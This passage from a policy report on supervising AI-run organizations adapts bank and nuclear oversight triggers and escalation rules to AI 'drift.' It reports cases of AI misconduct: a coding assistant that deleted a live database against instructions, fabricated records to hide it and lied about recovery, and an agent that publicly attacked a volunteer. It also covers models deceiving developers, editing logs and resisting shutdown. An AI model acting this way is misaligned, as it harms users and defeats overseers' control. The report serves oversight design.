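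If competing organizations run on the same model and the model may be at fault, the supervisor could pause the same activity at all of them. That removes the competitive disadvantage of pausing but leaves customers without an alternative, so it is practical only for activities that everyone can do without for a while. It doesn't work for a military unit, because the adversary will not pause. It would usually be better for human officers to take over the agents' decisions than for the unit to stop, and the officers need to have practiced doing so.

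Rivals may also file complaints to provoke a pause, especially if a few are enough to stop a competitor's sales for weeks. A supervisor can limit this by requiring some evidence that the complainant could not have made up, such as a bank record, before ordering an expensive pause.

Finally, outsiders may take a pause as proof of drift. Most paused organizations will be sound, but a customer who hears of the pause is unlikely to know that. At a 7.5% chance of drift, a pause is worth at most 19, or about a fifth of the cost of closing the organization for good. A sound organization could easily lose more than that if lenders and customers leave because of the pause.

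Keeping the pause confidential would avoid some of this harm, but customers will notice if orders stop. Secrecy also gives insiders a chance to profit, as some did while the SEC's questions were still private. A partial pause is easier to keep quiet because an organization can stop changing its models or signing new contracts without its customers noticing.

If a pause has to be public, the supervisor can announce how many earlier pauses ended without a finding. It can also require every organization to rehearse a short pause once a year, on a date it picks at random. Outsiders would then be less likely to take a brief stop as a sign of guilt.

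## Setting the thresholds that trigger each step

Questions, audits, pauses and shutdowns each need a trigger. A supervisor could decide case by case when to start them, but would have to defend ordering an expensive step, while few people would notice a delay. US bank regulators worked largely that way until 1991, when Congress replaced much of their discretion with fixed thresholds. These rules, known as prompt corrective action, were in force during a later, severe banking crisis.

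### Why Congress chose automatic triggers

In the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s, many US lenders failed and the funds that insure depositors took heavy losses. Critics blamed regulators for acting too late and too gently. In 1991 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that regulators did not always use the most forceful measures available, according to its later report *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011). Regulators call such leniency forbearance. It can look reasonable each time, because a weak bank might recover and closing it immediately angers its owners, staff and customers. If the bank does not recover, the delay may increase the insurance fund's losses.

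The 1991 law requires regulators to sort banks into five categories by capital and to act more severely as capital falls. A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left after the bank paid everyone else, so losses use it up before they reach depositors. The law's purpose, according to the U.S. Code, is to resolve banks' problems "at the least possible long-term loss" to the insurance fund.

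### The five categories and what follows from each

The current thresholds for national banks appear in eCFR's *Capital measures and capital categories*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
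| Undercapitalized | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

Common equity tier 1 is mostly ordinary shares and retained profits. Tier 1 adds a few other lasting forms of capital, and total capital adds some long-term debt and reserves. The first three ratios compare these amounts with the bank's assets weighted by risk, so a risky loan counts for more than a safe bond. The leverage ratio compares tier 1 capital with all unweighted assets. A bank must pass every test to count as well or adequately capitalized.

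Each category brings measures that the law requires and others that regulators may choose.

| Category | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Any bank | The bank may not pay a dividend or management fee that would leave it undercapitalized | |
| Undercapitalized | Regulators monitor the bank closely. It must file a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days. Until regulators accept the plan, it generally may not grow, buy companies, open branches or enter new lines of business | Any measure from the next row that regulators consider necessary |
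| Significantly undercapitalized | Regulators must take at least one measure from a list. Unless they find that it would not help, they must order a share sale or merger, limit dealings with affiliates and cap the interest paid on deposits. Senior executives get no bonuses or raises without approval | The rest of the list, such as shrinking the bank, ending risky activities, replacing directors or selling subsidiaries |
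| Critically undercapitalized | The bank needs permission for unusual transactions and must stop paying certain debts after 60 days. Regulators must put it in the hands of a receiver or conservator within 90 days | Another course of action, if it would serve the law's purpose better |

The 90-day rule has exceptions, but they are hard to use. To choose another course, the regulator must document why it is better and get the agreement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund. The exception lasts 90 days, after which the regulator must justify it again. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average in the quarter starting 270 days after it entered the category, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The only exception is for a bank that is solvent, has kept to its plan, has sustainable earnings and is reducing its share of bad loans, and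 the heads of both agencies must certify that it is viable. Regulators can therefore still delay, but a named official has to put the reasons in writing. A supervisor of AI-run organizations could adopt the same requirement without much difficulty.

Small banks that qualify can use a simpler test. They may report one figure, the community bank leverage ratio, and they count as well capitalized if it is high enough. In April 2026 regulators lowered the required level from 9% to 8%, starting on July 1, according to FDIC's *Agencies Finalize Changes to Community Bank Leverage Ratio* (2026). They also gave banks that fall out of compliance four quarters to recover, up from two. The requirement is still well above the 5% leverage ratio that other well capitalized banks need. The margin is necessary because the single ratio doesn't reflect how risky a bank's assets are.

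A grace period is also a threshold, measured in time. In the worked example, whose numbers are all assumptions, a drifted organization does $900 million of damage. If that damage builds up evenly over a year, a grace period of two quarters allows half of it and one of four quarters allows all of it. Long grace periods suit triggers set far from danger, such as the community bank ratio, and a supervisor should shorten them as the danger gets closer.

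### How the rule performed

Economists doubted the thresholds before any crisis had tested them. In the Boston Fed article *The Use of Capital Ratios to Trigger Intervention in Problem Banks*, Peek and Rosengren (1996) found that the rule was likely to act on a troubled bank only after examiners had already identified it. Examiners look at far more than capital, and capital is a lagging indicator, meaning it changes after the problem has done its damage. Another study, which GAO cites, found that most banks at significant risk of failure between 1984 and 1989 would not have counted as undercapitalized under the new rule.

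The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first real test. By 2011 more than 300 banks had failed, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of almost $60 billion. GAO followed every bank that fell into the bottom three categories between the start of 2006 and September 2010. Of these 569 banks, 270 failed and 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period. Another 46 closed or merged with little or no loss to the fund, and only 30 had clearly recovered. A further 25 banks failed without entering the bottom three categories.

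Few of these alarms were false, unlike flags that are right only 7.5% of the time, but the thresholds were accurate largely because they triggered late. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less. Of the 270 that went through the process and failed, 40% skipped the undercapitalized category, so regulators first applied the rule to them at one of the two lowest levels. Early in the crisis, banks that ran short of cash often failed before their capital fell far enough to cross a threshold, as Silicon Valley Bank did in 2023.

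All 270 banks cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that never entered the process. After GAO adjusted for the banks' condition, the process appeared to lower losses by one to three percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Those losses also suggest that raising the closure line would not have helped much. The line is 2% of assets, and the typical failed bank cost the fund more than ten times that share of its assets. Some of the gap probably came from selling assets in a hurry, but much of it must have been losses that the bank's reported capital did not yet include. The law caps the closure line at 65% of the minimum leverage ratio. That cap is 2.6% of assets today, so the line could rise by only 0.6 percentage points.

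Kupiec (2016), in *Fixing prompt corrective action*, criticizes the rule more harshly because the average loss rate on failed banks was higher under it than before. That does not show that the rule raised losses, because the crisis of 2007 was unusually severe and regulators said the rule was not designed for such a steep decline. GAO's comparison of banks within the same crisis is fairer and finds little effect either way. Neither comparison counts banks that avoided failure by raising capital early to stay above the thresholds.

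### Warnings that triggered nothing

GAO then checked whether other indicators would have given earlier warning, and found that bad loans, low earnings, a shortage of assets that a bank could sell quickly, and lending concentrated in a few sectors all helped predict failure one to two years ahead. A typical bank had about a 2.8% chance of failing within a year. The chance was 7.8% for a bank with unusually many bad loans (one standard deviation more) and 3.7% for a bank whose lending was unusually concentrated. A model that combined the indicators also picked out the banks that the capital thresholds missed. In early 2008, its average predicted chance of failure was about 20% for banks that later failed without triggering the rule, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

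Regulators had put 82.5% of the 252 failed banks that GAO checked on a watch list in the two years before they failed, a median of 631 days ahead. But no rule required regulators to do anything about a bank on a watch list. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action, even an informal one, until the last 180 days before they failed, and 28% received none until the last 90 days. Later in the crisis, these shares fell to 22% and 8%.

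The automatic triggers used a late indicator, while action on the early ones was voluntary and often slow. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, and they generally agreed. Of the 29 experts GAO surveyed, 23 wanted to modify the rule. The options they favored most were to adjust the capital thresholds for each bank's risks, to raise all the thresholds, and to add a trigger other than capital, such as the quality of a bank's loans. Kupiec proposes replacing the capital ratios with a bank's nonperforming asset coverage ratio, which compares its cushion against losses with its bad loans. He argues that this ratio would identify weak banks long before they fail. Regulators have since raised the tier 1 thresholds and added the common equity measure. They can also treat a bank as if it were in a lower category because of unsafe practices, but the automatic triggers still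 depend only on capital.

GAO notes that an early, sensitive threshold catches most troubled banks but also affects healthy ones, which may take expensive and unnecessary steps to avoid triggering it. A bank with a 7.8% chance of failing within a year will probably survive, just as an organization with a 7.5% chance of drift is probably sound. Neither figure would justify closure, but either could justify a mandatory letter or audit. The supervisor can therefore tie inexpensive compulsory steps to early, noisy indicators and reserve closure for late, accurate ones.

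### What the rule still achieves

Regulators told GAO that the rule was useful even though it did not prevent losses. It acts as a backstop if a bank contests and delays another order. State regulators, who often face strong pressure to leave a local bank alone, can point to a federal duty to close it. The rule also gave them useful instructions, since few of them had closed a bank after the savings and loan crisis. The 90-day period lets the FDIC and potential buyers examine the bank's assets before it closes. FDIC officials said this leads to higher bids.

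These are the regulators' opinions, and GAO's figures do not clearly show that any of this reduced losses. But acting consistently and on time matters even when the average loss stays the same, because a bank with powerful friends should not stay open longer than one without them. The rule did not fully achieve this either. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks were more likely than small ones to get financial help or extra time. Another objection was that the threat of closure discourages investors from putting money into a troubled bank when it needs it.

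The closure rule for an AI-run organization could serve the same limited purpose. If the owner, customers and suppliers know that a confirmed finding of drift leads to closure within 90 days unless a named person signs an exception, they can use that time to move their business and find someone to take over the work.

### Combining many indicators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its triggers on many indicators. Under its Reactor Oversight Process, which dates from 2000, power plants report performance figures every quarter and inspectors record problems they find. NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) describes how staff color-code each inspection finding by its importance to safety: green for very low, white for low, yellow for moderate and red for high. Staff then use a table called the action matrix to place each plant in one of five columns: "Licensee Response"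 (for plants with nothing worse than green), "Regulatory Response", "Degraded Performance", "Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone" and "Unacceptable Performance". A cornerstone is an area of safety or security that the NRC tracks separately.

The NRC's responses include extra inspections, meetings with managers and, at worst, an order to shut down. Staff can depart from the matrix only with the approval of the agency's executive director, who must tell the commissioners.

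The NRC also looks for small problems that share a cause. If inspectors record at least 20 findings in a year that involve human performance, or at least 12 that involve a plant's ability to find and fix its own problems, the NRC identifies a "cross-cutting theme". A theme that appears in three assessment letters in a row becomes a formal issue. An AI-run organization could set a similar threshold, such as 20 minor errors in a year that all trace back to agents skipping an approval.

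The NRC loosened the system considerably in 2026. In January, it announced in *Staff Requirements* (2026) that several white results would no longer add up to move a plant from the second column to the third. One yellow result now defines a degraded cornerstone. White findings that a plant identifies itself no longer count in the matrix, although inspectors still follow them up. In March, the commissioners voted for further changes. Combined with earlier changes and proposed changes to security inspections, these would cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. A staff proposal described in the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* would cut annual hours from 2,018 to 1,245. By June, the NRC had also added numerical thresholds for when inspectors should treat a problem as more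 than minor, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

The NRC's reasons for the changes are the industry's improved safety record, new technology, and instructions from Congress and the president to reduce unnecessary burdens. It is too early to say whether the changes will weaken oversight. As with the SEC's letters, a fall in the number of findings could simply reflect fewer inspections. The commissioners told staff to use data to check that the reduced program still identifies declining performance as early as possible.

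The practice of not counting problems that a plant reports itself would also suit AI-run organizations, because it rewards them for looking, and their agents can search their own records more thoroughly than an outsider can. The supervisor should still check each report, as the NRC does, because a drifted organization could report small errors to seem honest.

The decision to stop adding up white results is harder to defend as a general rule. In the worked example, a second flag with independent errors raises the chance of drift from 7.5% to about 39%, and a system that doesn't add up flags wastes that information. But a supervisor should add up flags only after checking that they have different explanations.

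### Criteria for escalating AI incidents

Governments have begun to write triggers for AI as well, mostly as rules about which incidents a company must report. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such criteria catch the incidents they should. It drew on AI law and rules from fields such as public health and finance to build a flowchart with eight criteria, which sorts incidents into those that need international coordination ("escalate"), those worth a warning or other support ("alert"), and the rest ("discard").

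An assessor first discards any incident that AI did not help cause or that existing rules exclude, which often includes military uses. Some events lead to escalation at once, even if nobody has been harmed: an AI system helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or a developer losing control. Otherwise the assessor groups the incident with any earlier ones that have the same root cause and rates the harm of the whole group from 1 to 5. Harm rated 4 or 5 leads to escalation if containing it takes more than one country. The remaining criteria cover permanent damage in one country that affects others, and near misses that reveal a weakness elsewhere.

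Gomez and colleagues applied the flowchart to ten incidents. Five led to escalation: a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude, large numbers of sexualized fake images made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. Three led to no action, including an alleged poison plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a role.

The other two led to alerts. One was an exposed database at a platform for AI agents. In the other, which is the closest of the ten to drift, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Nobody has identified the agent's operator. An alert seems reasonable, as the harm was limited but the next target might suffer more.

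The test is useful mainly for finding gaps. Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents and judged the results themselves, and they note that other assessors might decide differently. The test included no ordinary business events, so it cannot show how many false alarms the criteria would produce. The flowchart also depended on judgment in two of the five escalations. The fake images and the psychological harm reached the severe level only when treated as groups, and neither scored above 3 in any category of harm.

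They identify four features of current rules that cause regulators to miss incidents, and a supervisor could easily repeat each of them.

Thresholds that require confirmed harm can miss serious incidents. Under California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, the escape of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The EU AI Act also requires harm in most cases. But the developer who sees the escape usually cannot see what happens afterwards. The only trigger Gomez and colleagues found in the two laws that clearly works without harm is SB 53's provision on a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The equivalent in an AI-run organization would be an agent that edits its own logs, which should start an audit even if nothing is missing.

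Thresholds applied to each incident separately can miss harm that adds up. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 fake images an hour. One image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, but the millions together rate much higher. A supervisor who reviews odd payments one at a time could miss that a thousand small ones went to the same recipient. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance require firms to combine incidents that share a root cause.

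Nobody can apply a threshold without a way to measure it. The EU AI Act counts breaches of fundamental-rights obligations as serious incidents, but developers have no agreed way to measure one. SB 53 sets clear but very high thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's financial rules are in between, with several measurable tests, such as an outage of more than 24 hours or losses above €100,000.

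Some problems are continuous and have no starting date, so a trigger that requires an event would never switch on. For example, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users, or some 500,000 people, showed signs associated with psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger based on whether such a problem exists would always be on. Gomez and colleagues recommend setting a tolerance around the normal rate and acting on unusual changes, as banks do with fraud losses.

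Drift has no single event to report, and a firm's agents will always make some choices the owner dislikes, so the trigger has to be a rise in such choices above the firm's usual rate. A new organization has no record of that rate, but the owner can build one during the first months, while humans still approve most decisions.

### Warning levels for loss of control

In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, propose a scale for the danger that humans will lose the ability to restrain or correct AI systems. The scale has five warning levels, rising from a baseline of zero. Their method comes from intelligence agencies, which list in advance the signs that would precede an attack. The seven signs they list for AI are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission,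 pursuing a goal that only resembled the intended one in training, and gradual loss of safe behavior in a deployed model.

| Level | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Several research findings about the same sign, or isolated incidents in real use |
| 3, high | Repeated incidents across different uses, two or more signs in the same system, or signs becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
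| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm, or systems undermining safety measures |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma distinguishes level 3 from level 4 by whether people can still reverse the situation. They can at level 3, but that ability may start to break down at level 4. The scale does not assign a response to each level, but a supervisor should order a pause no later than level 3, because by level 4 the pause might not work.

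The scale also leaves a lot to interpretation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a 2025 incident in which an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing, created over 4,000 fake user records to hide it, and falsely said that nobody could restore the data. A supervisor could rate this as level 2, which covers isolated incidents, because the company contained the damage quickly. Another could rate it as level 4, because it involved concealment and harm as well as the three signs that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see in it (deception, self-preservation and scheming), all of which belong to that level. The ambiguity may arise because they designed the scale to describe AI risk in general, and they decline to say what level the world is at now. To use the scale for a single organization, a supervisor would need to replace words such as "isolated"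 and "widespread" with numbers.

### What a leading indicator should measure

Bad loans are an earlier sign of trouble at a bank than falling capital, because a borrower stops paying before the bank records the loss. In an AI-run organization, complaints, refunds and lawsuits are late signs, like falling capital, because they increase after the damage has started. A leading indicator has to measure something that changes before they do.

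A drifted organization can do serious damage only if its agents make choices that the owner would refuse and the people around it cannot stop those choices in time. A supervisor can try to measure both conditions.

To check the agents' choices, the supervisor could draw 50 recent decisions at random each month from its own copy of the logs and show the owner the facts of each case without the agents' answer. The indicator is the number of cases the owner decides differently. Suppose, as an illustration, that owners normally disagree with 4% of decisions and that drift raises this to 12%. A trigger of five or more disagreements would then flag about 73% of drifted organizations and 5% of sound ones. At the assumed base rate of 1%, a flagged organization would have a 13% chance of drift, which is enough for an audit. Most of the sampled decisions will be small, so the method gives early warning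 only if drift affects small decisions before large ones. It would miss agents that behave badly only on a few large decisions.

To assess control, the supervisor could measure how long humans need to take over the agents' work in a rehearsal, how much of the organization's money is tied up in commitments it cannot cancel, and how many permissions agents hold beyond those the owner approved. The figures should come from banks, cloud providers and the rehearsals.

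Measures of control also encourage better behavior. A bank that wants to avoid the regulators' thresholds holds more capital, as the regulators intended. Similarly, an AI-run organization that wants to avoid a trigger based on how long humans need to take over its work will make that work easier to take over. If the trigger is based on complaints, the organization might just make it harder to complain. The supervisor can safely publish a trigger if the easiest way to avoid it is to behave better, and should keep the others secret, as the SEC does with some of its criteria for choosing which filings to review.

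GAO could test its indicators against hundreds of failed banks, but a supervisor of AI-run organizations should expect to revise the first thresholds.

### How far apart to set the thresholds

The calculations for the worked example give thresholds as probabilities: audit above a 2.1% chance of drift, and shut down above 26.0%. A supervisor sees an indicator, though, and has to translate. Suppose that the indicator is a score. Scores at sound organizations follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores at drifted ones follow the same curve around a higher average, *m*. The score that corresponds to a given probability of drift is:

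*x* = *m*/2 + ln(*O*/*O*₀)/*m*

*O* is the odds of drift at the threshold (the probability divided by one minus itself), and *O*₀ is the odds before anyone looks at the score, which are 1 to 99. If *m* is 2.12, flagging scores above 1.28 catches 80% of drifted organizations and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, as the example assumes. The formula then gives a trigger of 1.42 for an audit and 2.73 for a shutdown.

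| Score | Sound organizations | Drifted organizations | Chance of drift | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.42 | 914 | 2.4 | 0.3% | None |
| 1.42 to 2.73 | 73 | 4.9 | 6.2% | Audit |
| Above 2.73 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 47% | Shut down |

Using both triggers is worth about 3,650, compared with 3,212 for auditing every organization that scores above 1.28. Most of the improvement comes from closing the few organizations with extreme scores without auditing them first, since an audit would miss 30% of them.

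The upper trigger is also less reliable, because it depends on how often sound organizations get extreme scores, and supervisors will have seen few such cases. Suppose that 1% of sound organizations score very high for a harmless reason, such as an accounting error. The chance that an organization scoring above 2.73 has drifted then falls from 47% to 17%, and auditing that group is worth about 1,330, compared with about 870 for closing it. A supervisor should therefore confirm an extreme score from a second source before ordering a shutdown.

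Thresholds also need enough time between them. If an indicator worsens at speed *v*, the supervisor reads it every *i* days, and a step takes *t* days to produce a result, the next threshold should be at least this much further on:

*g* = *v*(*i* + *t*)

If the thresholds are too close together, the organization may reach the next one before the supervisor has learned anything from the last step. China's stock-market halts of 2016, at falls of 5% and 7%, are an extreme case, because the market could fall the remaining two points within minutes. The banking rule has a milder version of this problem. A bank has 45 days to file its plan and regulators have 60 days to judge it, 105 days in all. If the bank's leverage ratio drops from 4% to the closure line in two quarters, that leaves about 77 days for the plan to work, and much of that time may pass before regulators see the next quarterly report.

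Suppose that off-budget spending at a drifting AI-run firm rises by one percentage point a week, that the supervisor checks it weekly, and that a round of questions takes 20 days. The gap between the threshold for questions and the threshold for a pause should then be about four points, so if questions start at 2%, a pause should not start before 6%. Checking daily reduces the gap to three points. If that is still too wide because spending 5% off budget would do serious harm, the supervisor should shorten the round of questions rather than simply lower the first threshold, which would flag many more sound firms. With daily checks and a six-day round, the gap would be only one point.

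The number of steps depends on how much each piece of evidence shifts the odds of drift. In the worked example, a flag multiplies those odds by eight, and an audit is the best response over a range of odds spanning a factor of about 16. If a supervisor divided that range into three levels of audit, each would span a factor of about 2.5, and a single flag could move an organization past two of them. Finer levels are useful only with finer indicators, or with evidence that arrives in small amounts, such as a daily count of disputed payments.

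No gap between thresholds is wide enough to handle a sudden change. If an organization replaces the model behind all its agents, its conduct could change within an hour, but the score won't reflect this until the next reading. The supervisor can cover this case with a trigger that does not depend on a score. Any change of model or standing instructions that the owner did not approve should start an audit on the day the supervisor learns of it.

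## Moving cases up, down or straight to the strongest response

Thresholds determine when a step should start, but evidence builds up over months, and someone has to keep deciding whether to move the case. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, is a well-documented example of a case that stalled at the mild steps.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The bank served mainly young technology and health-care companies. Its assets grew by 198% from 2019 to 2021, compared with a median of 33% at 19 similar banks, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). The bank put much of its deposits into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. Many customers had deposits above the insurance limit, so they had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

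Examiners from the Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal regulator, noticed many of the weaknesses. They usually responded with a "matter requiring attention", a written finding that a bank must fix a problem, or a more urgent version that requires immediate attention. GAO lists 10 findings for 2018, 14 for 2019 and 19 for 2021, counting both kinds together. In 2021 examiners called the bank's management of liquidity risk (the risk of running out of cash) "below supervisory expectations". GAO examined 16 of the concerns sent between January 2018 and March 2023, and all of them clearly described what the bank had to correct.

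Officials told GAO that the bank had three times as many concerns as an average bank in its supervisory group. In July 2022 they began an informal enforcement action, the next step up, but had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later. The capital thresholds did not help, because the bank's parent company still had a higher capital ratio than the average for companies its size.

Signature Bank, which the FDIC supervised, had a similar history and failed two days later. Several recommendations about its liquidity, first made in 2018, were still open in 2023, and the FDIC took its first enforcement action the day before the failure.

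In the worked example, whose numbers are all assumptions, a drifted organization does $900 million of damage, spread evenly over a year. An eight-month delay would allow $600 million of that damage.

### Rules and discretion

GAO found that the Federal Reserve's procedures contained no measurable criteria for escalation. Examiners had to weigh ten factors, including the number and materiality of open findings, but had no guidance on how many findings were too many or which issues counted as material. GAO recommended clearer procedures with measurable criteria.

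Federal Reserve officials replied that they had designed the procedures to leave room for judgment, so that examiners could adapt to each bank's circumstances. They said specific criteria might limit examiners when a new kind of risk appeared. FDIC officials told GAO that the warning signs of past crises might not be relevant to the next one. Anyone writing rules about drift should take this objection seriously, because there are few past cases to learn from. It is a weaker defense of the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, where rapid growth, unstable deposits and rising interest rates were all familiar dangers that examiners had largely spotted.

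The bank's examiners generally called the procedures clear and easy to apply but still did not escalate in time, which is evidence against GAO's own diagnosis. They may have needed a deadline for deciding more than a numerical threshold.

In August 2023, the FDIC adopted guidance that sets something close to a deadline for deciding whether to escalate a case. If a serious concern is repeated or uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle, examiners must consider an enforcement action, and anyone who decides against one must justify the decision in writing to regional managers. GAO found that this would have required examiners to consider enforcement at Signature Bank as early as 2019, though they might still have decided against it. The guidance set no time limit for the written justification. The FDIC planned to go further and expect escalation when a serious concern is repeated or uncorrected.

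According to GAO's second *Bank Supervision* report (2024), the Federal Reserve had agreed to GAO's recommendation but had not carried it out by November 2024. The report also looked at who makes the decision. Examiners of two FDIC-supervised banks complained of managers who changed conclusions without consulting them or were not open to other views. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had a procedure for recording disagreements between examiners and their superiors, and generally followed it.

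A supervisor of AI-run organizations can combine a rule with discretion by making escalation the default after a set time and letting a named person stop it with written reasons. The time allowed should shrink as the evidence of drift grows. After a first flag, when the chance of drift is 7.5%, each day's delay before an audit adds an expected $129,000 of preventable damage. After a second flag, when the chance is 39%, each day adds about $680,000. Waiting thirty days after a first flag therefore costs about as much as waiting six days after a second.

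### The complaint about too many findings

Banks and some regulators draw the opposite lesson from Silicon Valley Bank's failure. In *Modernizing financial regulation*, a July 2026 speech, Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, noted that the bank had dozens of open findings when it failed and concluded that "more findings do not equal better supervision".

GAO's figures give this some support. Of the 17 concerns open at the end of 2019, only three related to liquidity and risk management, the weaknesses that later helped cause the bank's failure. The other 14 also took up managers' and examiners' time. The same fact can also support GAO, since a rule that ranked concerns by importance would have picked out those three. Both sides agree that the supervisor had the right information and gave it too little weight.

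The complaint applies at least as strongly to AI-run organizations. An auditor's software can find thousands of small departures from procedure in a year of agent logs. If each one becomes a formal finding, the owner will be unable to tell which ones matter.

### The 2026 rule on matters requiring attention

On August 27, 2026, the OCC and the FDIC finalized a rule, effective November 2, that limits what examiners may put in a formal finding. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but issued guidance with a similar aim, Guynn and Williams's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026). The table compares the rule, as OCC (2026) explains it, with the April version of the guidance, which the Federal Reserve updated again in September.

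| Response | OCC and FDIC rule | Federal Reserve guidance, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation, which the bank may ignore | Any weakness below the bar for a finding | Same |
| Matter requiring attention | An imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to do material financial harm under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions, or a violation of banking law | A deficiency with "a significant probability of significant harm", or a violation of law |
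| Enforcement action over an unsafe practice | An imprudent practice that is *likely* to do material financial harm | "An abnormal probability of abnormal harm" |

Harm that has already happened also qualifies at the two upper levels. Under the OCC and FDIC rule, a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund qualifies at those levels too. The OCC and the FDIC argue that examiners should spend their time on risks that can make a bank fail, and that paperwork and process had taken time away from these. The OCC expects the banks it supervises to save more than $100 million a year.

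The agencies asked whether they should define "likely" as a number, such as 10% or 51%. They decided against it because they thought a figure would rest on subjective assumptions and give a false sense of precision. Harm must be more than speculative or possible, but need not be more likely than not. The agencies also set no time limit within which the harm must be likely.

Critics object that examiners would have to wait too long to act. Five Democratic senators wrote to the agencies that the proposal would stop examiners from "addressing problems before they fester", according to the Senate Banking Committee. American Banker's *Warren targets narrowed bank risk oversight proposal* reports that they also said it would make regulators ignore unlikely catastrophes. Americans for Financial Reform's *AFREF Opposes Trump Administration Efforts to Weaken Bank Supervision* (2025) described the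 proposal as confining findings to clear legal violations and near-term quantifiable losses. That description overstates the limits, since the agencies don't require a quantified loss and allow findings about foreseeable shocks.

The point about catastrophes is harder to answer. In the worked example, a shutdown breaks even at an 11.1% chance of drift because drift would do nine times as much damage as a shutdown. If the damage from drift were ten times greater, the break-even point would be 1.1%. A single required probability for every size of harm will therefore be too high for the worst harms. The rule lowers the amount of harm that counts as material at riskier banks, but not the required probability.

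The OCC and the FDIC say examiners could have caught Silicon Valley Bank's problem early under the new standard, because in 2022 they could reasonably have foreseen that interest rates would rise sharply and issued a finding about the bank's exposure. But the bank already had many findings. It never faced a completed enforcement action, which has a higher bar than a finding. Defenders of the rule could reply that a bank with only three or four findings would have faced action sooner. Nobody can test that, and the rule has been in force for only a month. The OCC concedes that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of risks, though it thinks this unlikely.

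Examiners also can no longer turn an observation into a formal finding just because the bank has ignored it through several examinations. The bank or its surroundings must change first. This makes sense if sound banks often decline optional advice, because a refusal is then weak evidence of a problem. It would be a poor rule for the owner of an AI-run organization, because repeatedly disregarding what the owner has asked for is what defines drift.

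### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known theory of escalation is in Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They picture a regulator's responses as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, license suspension and, at the tip, permanent loss of the license. The regulator starts at the base, moves up if the firm refuses to cooperate, and moves back down when the firm cooperates.

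Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator whose only penalty is closure will seldom dare to use it, and that firms know this. Intermediate penalties are believable, and the prospect of closure makes the softer steps work. They also argue that many firms will comply once someone explains the problem, and that punishing them first wastes money and may make them resist. They drew on earlier work by John Scholz, who treated enforcement as a repeated game. In such a game, a firm that expects to deal with the regulator for years does best by cooperating if the regulator cooperates first, retaliates against evasion and then forgives.

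Tests of the theory have given it mixed support. Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker (2009) found only partial confirmation of the theory's predictions among Australian firms that the national competition regulator had investigated. Peter Mascini and Eelco van Wijk (2009) found that inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority often disagreed about how to treat the same case, and that firms sometimes misread an inspector's approach. A firm that mistakes advice for a threat will not respond as the theory predicts.

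The pyramid also assumes that the regulated firm knows it has something to lose. This is true of the owner of an AI-run organization, but the agents may be indifferent to fines, and a threat of shutdown could prompt some of them to interfere with the means of stopping them. A drifted organization might also cooperate at every early step because the questions do not concern what it is hiding. Refusal to cooperate should therefore count as evidence of drift, but cooperation should count as much weaker evidence against it.

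### Harrington's two groups

Winston Harrington's *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) offers a possible explanation for why most US firms seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time, even though inspections were infrequent and fines were rare and small. In Harrington's model, the regulator seldom inspects one group of firms and often inspects a second. A firm caught breaking the rules moves to the second group, and one that passes inspection there may move back.

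Suppose that the first violation brings no fine, only the move. A firm in the closely watched group will comply if its cost of complying, *c*, satisfies:

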